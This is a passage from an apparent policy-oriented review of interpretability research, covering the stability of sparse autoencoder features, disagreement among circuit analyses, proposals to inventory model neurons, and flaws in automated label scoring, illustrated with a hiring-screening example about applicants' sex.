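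Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs), and about 10 percent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 percent). Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 percent.

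The unstable features seem to matter less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The few features with the largest effects can be an exception. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The paper traces this to a few extremely large values in the activations, which put most of the variance along one direction. A dictionary can rebuild that direction from dozens of partly aligned features whose other parts cancel out, and each run produces a different set. Removing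 one of these features upsets the cancellation and harms the predictions, so the feature looks important.

An inventory sorted by effect could therefore begin with dozens of entries that arose by chance in training. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction raised the shared portion of the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, the shared portion still ranged from 44 to 68 percent.

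The amount of training text matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on less text with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match in the 500-million-token dictionary, rising to 29 percent with 50 million tokens. Yet reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to that with 500 million. A developer could therefore stop training when reconstruction stopped improving and publish a list that more training would have changed considerably.

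### Changing the size

Two teams could also choose different dictionary sizes, and a larger dictionary often splits broad features into narrower ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to see what the extra features contributed. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. Other features overlapped with ones already in the smaller dictionary, so adding them made the reconstruction worse until Leask and colleagues removed their counterparts.

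Larger dictionaries also combine concepts into single features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine can give every combination its own feature and describe the blue square with just one. Training favours the second because it rewards using fewer features at a time, even though "blue square" contains no information beyond "blue" and "square".

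To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the directions of the 49,152 features in a first. The second dictionary broke a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and a feature for rugby into sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Such mixtures were only partial breakdowns, explaining about 55 percent of the variance in the original directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing.

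In a screening tool, a small dictionary might have separate features for "woman" and "engineer", while a larger one might have "woman engineer" and "woman nurse". A regulator who searched the larger list for "woman" would find several entries, none of which covered all women. A test that neutralised only one of them would understate the effect of sex on interview rates. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list, though they studied only two small models and did not test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

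### Causes and a remedy

Nelson and colleagues blame the one-step encoder and the separate features for opposite concepts. They also blame features that are active together and have such similar directions that several combinations of them rebuild an activation almost equally well.

Their remedy lets strengths be negative, penalises similar directions among features likely to be active together, and gives the encoder five steps to refine its answer. They tested it on artificial data made from 4,096 known concepts. For each input, they measured what share of the features active in either of two runs were active in both. The share was 11 percent for a standard TopK dictionary and 99.7 percent with the full remedy.

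On real activations from Pythia-160M, the full remedy's share was 38 percent, slightly worse than the standard dictionary's 40 percent. Allowing negative strengths without the other two changes raised the share to 63 percent. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the full version's remaining problem is in training, because its reconstructions were the most accurate they tested.

They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild activations equally well while switching on different features for the same text. Two teams could then publish identical lists of directions and still disagree about whether "woman" was active on the netball player's application.

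### Why does the atomic-features study find more stability?

The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues predicts that dictionaries of different sizes share their most common features, and they found that about 70 percent of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary persisted in every larger one. Dictionary size may explain part of the apparent conflict with Paulo and Belrose, who found that two dictionaries for Pythia-160M had less in common the more features they contained. Their figures of 42 and 30 percent came from dictionaries about 8 and 32 times as large as one with 4,096 features. The comparisons also differed. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds, while Peng and colleagues looked for each feature in larger dictionaries, which offer more candidates for a match.

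Differences between the models could explain some of the gap. Peng and colleagues studied one vector per text, while Paulo and Belrose used activations for individual tokens, which must also encode details such as punctuation and parts of words. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, while the 70 percent figure uses only decoder directions.

Average similarity can make two dictionaries look more consistent than the share of features that match. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries, measured as the average similarity of matched features. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass a threshold of 0.7. A rule that required "80 percent consistency" would have to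 specify whether it meant the average similarity or the share of features above a threshold.

### When competent teams choose different settings

Real teams would differ in more than their seeds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much a statement for a regulator depends on choices that a competent analyst could defend. Mahale examined circuits, which are maps of the components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. The behaviour here was GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name.

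Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to disable a component, how to score the result and how high a score to require. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the plan in a public repository before running the main experiment. The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven search methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score. The other 7,561 produced a result.

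A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. It classified the behaviour as coming mainly from early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The program produced nine different statements. The most common was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1 percent of the results, followed by "late layers, sparse", with 28.5 percent. These two statements contradict each other about where the same behaviour arises in the same model.

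The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − [sum of n × (n − 1) for every statement] / [N × (N − 1)]

Here n is the number of specifications that gave a particular statement, and N is the total number of specifications. Suppose ten teams study a model, and five give one statement, three give another and two give a third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of teams, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is the share that disagree, 1 − 28/90, or about 69 percent. Mahale's specifications had a flip rate of 73.2 percent, and the highest possible with nine statements is about 89 percent.

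Mahale proposes accepting a statement for filing only if enough specifications agree on it:

share giving the commonest statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 20 percent, eight of the ten teams would have to agree, so the five-way agreement in the example would fail. Mahale's 41.1 percent would also fail at tolerances of 20, 10 and 5 percent. The company would have to declare which settings it considered defensible, cite a source for each, publish the program that writes the statements and report how often the method produced nothing. The regulator would not have to decide which setting was right. But the company would choose the range of settings, and a narrow range would make agreement easy. Agreement would also not prove a statement true, because all the settings could share the same flaw.

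The headline flip rate is partly due to differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the rate fell to 27.1 percent. This is a fairer measure of disagreement about which layers matter, but still high for a legal document. Standardising how circuits are scored, the most influential of the seven choices, left a flip rate of 59.4 percent.

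Mahale studied one small model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. The results may not apply to concept inventories, because a circuit describes how components produce one behaviour and an inventory lists what a model represents. Nobody can infer from the 73.2 percent how often two teams would disagree about a feature for sex. A regulator could still use the method, by varying the settings of a dictionary and counting how often an entry's main claim changed.

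### Could different lists be equally true?

A developer could reply that two different lists can both be accurate, just as a road atlas and a walking map of the same county can both be accurate while showing different things. This reply works well for features that split or recombine, because "blue square" conveys the same information as "blue" plus "square".

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern among unstable features. Individual features rarely reappeared in another run, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Separate runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but represented it with different features.

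Nelson and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that if researchers want the model's true mechanism, two runs that give different mechanisms cannot both be correct. The disagreement is partly about what a list is for, but experiments can settle some cases. If two descriptions are equivalent, changing the model according to either one should have the same effect.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports this kind of test on image models. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its match, which came from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared how the two removals changed the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed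 when Li shuffled the matches. A pair with similar directions can fail because the two features are active on different parts of an image.

Mahale's circuits do not look equivalent either. Two circuits got the same examples right hardly more often than chance would predict from their accuracies. "Early layers" and "late layers" are also not the same answer at different levels of detail. The developer's reply therefore explains some differences between lists, but a regulator should not accept it without an intervention test.

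A rule that depended on the number of entries, or on whether a particular entry appeared, could treat even equivalent lists differently. The rule would have to specify the layer, the type and size of dictionary, the number of active features, the training text and how much of it to use, and any direction to remove beforehand. Specifying the seed as well would make two teams' lists match, but the match would show only that they had followed the same instructions. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every dictionary in its first Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect that choice.

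A better rule would require the developer to do several runs with different seeds and report how often each entry reappeared and how it measured this. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting this stability alongside reconstruction error. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. But a list limited to stable features would probably omit some rare concepts, so the developer should mark unstable entries instead of deleting them.

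The rule could also specify the question and leave the choice of dictionary open. Ten teams could each estimate how much neutralising the applicant's sex changed interview rates, and the regulator could apply Mahale's criterion to whether each found a change of more than two percentage points. Their dictionaries could then differ as long as their answers agreed. The rule would still have to specify the test applications, how to neutralise sex and how to measure the change.

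## Could the model's own neurons serve as the list?

Training fixes a model's neurons, so a list of them would not depend on a random seed or a choice of dictionary size. Anyone who has the weights can count and number the neurons, so an auditor would notice straight away if a developer's list skipped neuron 4,071 in layer 12. An auditor could not detect a concept missing from a dictionary this way.

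The weights also fix what each neuron can add to the residual stream. In Alibaba's Qwen models, a neuron combines two readings of the incoming vector x:

output = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

vector added to the residual stream = output × d

Here g, u and d are lists of numbers in the weights, and σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). σ(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative, so the first reading acts as a gate. Readings of 3 and 2 give an output of about 5.7. Changing the second reading to −2 makes the output about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts the vector it would otherwise have added. Readings of −3 and 2 give an output of only about −0.3, because the gate is almost closed.

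A neuron's strong positive and strong negative outputs can have unrelated triggers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that the input directions that trigger the two signs are roughly at right angles to each other. Researchers therefore describe each sign, called a pole, separately.

### Why the field left neurons

The best-known problem case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes two results from 2023. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable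 by its most generous measure.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two more reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and a single fact seemed to be spread over many neurons. Superposition could explain the unrelated triggers, and dictionary learning offered a way around them. As late as 2025, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reported that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, directions found by principal component analysis gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did.

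### What the 2026 figures measure

The case for going back to neurons began when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a behaviour takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. On one grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control what the model did.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, then estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

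The 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations the auditor looks at and on what counts as one job. Cammarata's neuron for the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and counts it as orderly, because each step leads to the next. A person who saw only the first and last triggers would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide. A regulator would have to settle both questions before using it as a pass mark.

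*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward blocks are divided into many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero on every pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the normal loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token would fall from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent.

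Different neurons are strong on different tokens, so this does not make 92 percent of them unnecessary. It does mean that a description can concentrate on a neuron's strong activations and still cover most of its effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one role or one role with far more effect than the rest. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

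To test the descriptions, they gave each one to a judge model and asked whether the neuron would activate on a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when it had to tell activating passages from random ones. That comparison is easy because random passages rarely mention Colorado or anything like it, so a description as loose as "places in the American West" might do nearly as well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. As with a probe, false alarms could outnumber correct flags if the neuron rarely activated. If it activated on 100 passages out of 100,000, a judge that was wrong 5 percent of the time would flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly.

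The 73 percent figure comes from a more demanding test, which measures how much of the harm to a model's predictions from removing a neuron can be undone using the neuron's description. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the description, had it guess the neuron's activation on each token where the activation was strong, and replaced the real values with the guesses. The guesses undid 73 percent of the damage that perfect guesses would have undone. For instance, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and perfect guesses could recover 0.008 of that, the model's guesses would have recovered about 0.006. An inventory entry that passed this test would give some information about how the neuron affects the model, as well as which texts activate it.

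Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel. It would look polysemantic if judged only by the text that activates it, and the existing automated description of when it activates does not mention John. The 1 percent figure counts only mixed contributions, so many neurons could still have unrelated triggers.

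All these results depend on the texts that researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A developer of a screening tool could add job applications, because a neuron description based on web pages might not hold for a list of hobbies on a résumé.

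### How many neurons does one token need?

The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the sparsity test around. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token was far higher. The same happened in every family of dense models, meaning models without experts:

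| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a 500-token application, the largest Gemma 3 model would need about 143 million neuron activations. No one could read all their descriptions to find out why an applicant was rejected. A single decision may involve far fewer activations, as in the grammar task, but someone would have to find out which ones matter.

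inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test looked sparser than it would have if it had covered the whole model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Once that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, compared with 7.8 percent of the expert neurons they reported on. Ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together.

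These findings limit the claim about sparsity, but they do not show that the neurons are hard to describe. A larger model might use more neurons per token because it has learned more relevant information. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

### Is there superposition in neurons?

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. If networks mix concepts because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should have stranger mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, the image model behind much of that evidence, across a 300-fold range of sizes. Instead of stranger mixtures, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy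 to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after Cammarata changed the architecture and kept the size and training data the same.

That is good evidence about one family of image models. For language models, Linsefors (2026) proposes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that concepts overlap in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons. Overlap in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Linsefors also points to a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer working components in the feed-forward blocks than there were neurons. If concepts overlapped in the neurons because there were too few neurons, one would expect more components than neurons.

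Other researchers still assume the opposite. Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context, though they gave this as background and did not test it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed to use few neurons at a time. The model's neurons scored 43 percent higher on a test of automatic descriptions than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, so ordinary training may make neurons harder to describe than they need to be.

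Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the text that activated a neuron most strongly was about as easy to tell apart from other text as the text that most strongly activated a transcoder feature (a transcoder is a dictionary trained to imitate a feed-forward block). When they also sampled weaker activations, neurons did noticeably worse. An inventory of neurons would therefore have to state the range of activation strengths that each description covers.

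### How long would the inventory be?

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons in each:

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons

1,638,400 × 2 = 3,276,800 poles

At ten words per pole, the list would be about 33 million words long. It would have somewhat fewer entries than the 5 million in a set of dictionaries covering every layer of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, and no dictionary would need to be trained. By Cammarata's estimates, about 2.9 million poles would have one main job, 230,000 would have two, and between 65,500 and 131,000 would have no explanation.

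A gap that large could easily include what a regulator most wanted to know. But the developer could publish the layer and number of every unexplained pole, which is impossible for the concepts a dictionary misses. A regulator could then ask the developer to neutralise all the unexplained poles together and report how interview rates changed. The unexplained poles might also be concentrated in particular layers. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features hardly ever matched single neurons in the early layers, and they suggest the neurons there may be more polysemantic.

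### Is a list of neuron jobs a list of concepts?

Even a perfect description of every neuron could leave out concepts the model uses. Neurons are only the middle layer of each feed-forward block, but the gender direction that Karvonen and Marks neutralised was in the residual stream. If the residual stream does store concepts in superposition, as Linsefors expects, they would still have to be disentangled. A list of neurons, like a dictionary, would also leave out what attention does.

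Some specific concepts have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the unit that best detected each phrase activated most strongly on the phrase itself. Transcoder features did so for 75.6 percent of phrases and neurons for almost none, although in a newer mixture-of-experts Gemma model neurons did so for 20.1 percent. They also report that the transcoder features that reappear with a new random seed are mainly those that match a neuron, which is true of their smallest transcoder (7,600 of 9,800) but not their largest (10,500 of 22,000). A list of neurons would therefore miss more than half of the largest transcoder's recurring features.

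A concept can also be spread over several neurons. Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* that it could answer by first identifying Simba and then naming Scar. Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and similar questions. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced the activations of every possible combination of them (4,096 in total) with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Replacing all 12 changed the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, replacing either of two combinations with no neuron in common was enough to change it.

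If sex worked the same way in a screening model, a regulator who searched the list for "woman" might find one group of neurons and miss another that could produce the same decision on its own. Neutralising the first group could then make the model look fair. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

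Many entries would not be concepts in the sense needed for a disclosure rule. For example, "Adds the name John" describes what a component does, and an applicant could not learn from it how the model represented her. A direction can also mean different things at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so neurons may not behave this way, but the result is a reason to test an entry at more than one strength.

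The sharpest criticisms of Cammarata's essay came before Tigges and colleagues published their results. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. The November experiments partly address Potts's criticism but not Hilton's, because 1.6 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and describing neurons separately reveals little about how they work together. Cammarata agreed that how much combinations matter is an open question.

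A developer could still use the list as an index for finding concepts to test. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) chose neurons by what triggers them and what they contribute, without any training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. For hiring, the developer could find the neurons related to women and measure how they affect interview rates.

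The result could depend on how the developer switched the neurons off. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 percent. Giving the same neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model's performance depended on the neurons being on, but they didn't indicate which country the question was about. A developer that only set neurons to zero could similarly mistake neurons the model uses for every applicant for ones that represent sex, so it should also replace their values on a woman's application with those from a matching man's.

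## Are the labels accurate, and does the model act on what they name?

An inventory entry labeled "the applicant is a woman" can have the wrong label, or it can correctly track whether the applicant is a woman but have no influence on the model's decision. Developers check the label by scoring it and check the influence by intervening on the model, but a bad entry can pass either check.

### How a judge scores a label

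As with neuron descriptions, a judge model tests a feature's label by using it to predict where the feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares several versions of this test. In detection, the judge predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the label. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

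With an open Llama model as judge, the paper estimates that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. At that rate, scoring 5 million features by detection would cost about $29,000. People also rated 81 of the labels, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

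One feature in the paper resembles the entry a regulator would want. Its label describes feminine pronouns and "nouns indicating female presence", and the label scored 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. The label is probably accurate for words like "she" and "her", but we can't tell from these scores whether the feature activates when the only hint that someone is a woman is a mention of netball.

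### Near misses

A label's score also depends on which inactive passages the judge sees. Suppose a feature represents "the applicant is a woman", but its label is "the text mentions women". In this invented example, each test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not:

| Label | "Yes" to active passages | "Yes" to random passages | "Yes" to near misses | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with near misses |
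| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The text mentions women" | 48 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 96% | 53% |
| "The applicant is a woman" | 47 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 96% | 93% |

The two labels look equally accurate on random passages, but on near misses, such as applications from men who worked at a women's shelter, the broad label is little better than guessing.

The developer's text may not contain the examples that would show a label is too broad. If every netball player in the text were a woman, a feature for "woman who plays netball" could get a perfect score with the label "netball". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the developer's text, the labelling model will probably write "Tom", and the judge will give this label a perfect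 score. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the real activations. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Tests that check only whether a feature is active can also miss labels that are wrong about how strongly it activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a wrong one. Both labels identified the same scenes as active, but the wrong label reversed which scene activated the feature more strongly. The paper's own scoring method was 0.42 points better than detection at favoring the correct label.

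### What else can produce a high score?

The way software builds a test can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for GPT-2. Passages that did not activate the feature averaged 3.6 marked tokens, and passages that did averaged 1.9. A rule that counted the marks, and was given the number that inactive passages carried, scored 0.969 without using any label. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838. On 500 new features, a similar rule without that extra information still scored higher than the models, 0.902 to 0.844.

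These results do not show that the judges exploited the marks. When Chen removed the clue, one judge's average score stayed the same. In a separate simulation test on passages cut at random points, the judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it used the right labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. The labels therefore carry information, but the raw score does not show how much. Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best score a rule can get without the label.

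Scores for individual labels are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 features in each of two models, changing the example passages, the source of the text, the labelling model or the wording. They measured:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. Drawing new passages from the same text gave detection a reliability of only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. Rewording the labels had little effect on detection, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93. The reliability of fuzzing, which agreed best with people's ratings in the earlier comparison, did not exceed 0.35 under any change.

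Average scores were much steadier, so a developer could report the average accuracy of its labels with more confidence than the accuracy of any one label. The reliability measure gives low values when all the labels are about equally good, because small random differences then outweigh the real ones. Even so, whether an individual entry met a pass mark would depend heavily on which passages the developer happened to draw. For an entry as important as sex, the developer could reduce the role of chance by scoring the label on thousands of applications.

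### Random models and random dictionaries

An accurate label may describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies could not predict text, yet for the largest model, the labels for the copy's features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained model's features. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

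A likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so a dictionary can find a direction for "netball" and the label "netball" will be correct. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random models' features tended to keep responding to only one or a few, a difference the label scores did not reflect.

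However, the random copies of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not prove that dictionaries have found learned concepts, not that dictionaries fail to find them.

Korznikov and colleagues also scored the labels of their partly random dictionaries. In one version, they kept each feature's direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction and trained everything else normally. The labels averaged 0.87 in detection, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries. This was the easy kind of test, because the inactive passages were random.

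These dictionaries were also only partly random, because a direction of length 1 with a component of 0.8 along its random starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned one. When the researchers fixed each feature's encoder vector at random, so that training could not change what the feature detected, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against dictionaries. A developer could address this criticism by publishing the score of a partly random dictionary beside that of its own dictionary.

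### One label for many features

Even a correct label may not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed the labels that experts had assigned by hand to 722 features from two models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

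Some of this overlap is harmless because the features came from two models and many layers, and the same concept can appear in several places. But ten features labelled "she" came from a single component of a single layer, as did nine labelled "he". If an inventory contained ten entries labelled "she", a regulator who ordered the developer to neutralise "the feature for 'she'" would not have specified which one.

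Detection cannot reveal this problem because it tests each feature alone. McCann proposes a discrimination score. The developer picks neighbours, which are features usually active on the same texts as the feature being tested. For each neighbour, the developer finds pairs of texts, one that activates the tested feature but not the neighbour and one that does the reverse. If the label is specific enough, the judge should rate the tested feature's text as the better match. A score of 0.5 means the label does not separate the feature from its neighbours. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this costs roughly 32 times as much as detection, or nearly $1 million for 5 million entries at the prices above. A large developer could afford that, but McCann has not yet tried the method.

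Comparing features can also expose gaps that no single label would reveal. *DECODE* (2026) describes an expert who compared two features. One activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", much as absorption could leave netball players out of a feature for "woman".

### Tests with human annotations

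*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* replaces the judge with descriptions that people had already attached to photographs. The researchers matched features from two image models to these descriptions, such as a bird's breast pattern. They then used an image generator to change one property at a time, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one, and measured:

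score = change in activity for the added property − change in activity for the removed property

If the features for "spotted" always switched on and those for "plain" always switched off, the score would be 1 − (−1) = 2. Untrained dictionaries scored near zero, well below trained ones. But on one older measure of dictionary quality, an untrained dictionary scored higher than the trained ones.

The edits also affected features matched to unedited properties, which should have stayed the same. These features switched on or off in about 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for everyday scenes. Some features responded to the setting instead of the object. The four photographs that most strongly activated a feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball.

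These were image models with dictionaries of at most 4,096 features, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The method would still suit job applications. A developer could change only the cues to an applicant's sex and check whether the feature for "woman" switched. This would test what the feature responds to, but to find out whether the model acts on it, the developer has to change the feature itself.

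### Removing, steering and swapping

Three common interventions change a feature's strength while the model is running. Removal sets the strength to zero, which tests whether the model's usual answer depends on the feature. Steering increases the strength, or adds the feature where it was absent, which tests whether the feature can influence the answer. Swapping gives the feature the strength it has on another text. For example, if a woman's application and a matching application from a man get different marks, swapping the feature's strength between them tests how much of the difference depends on that feature.

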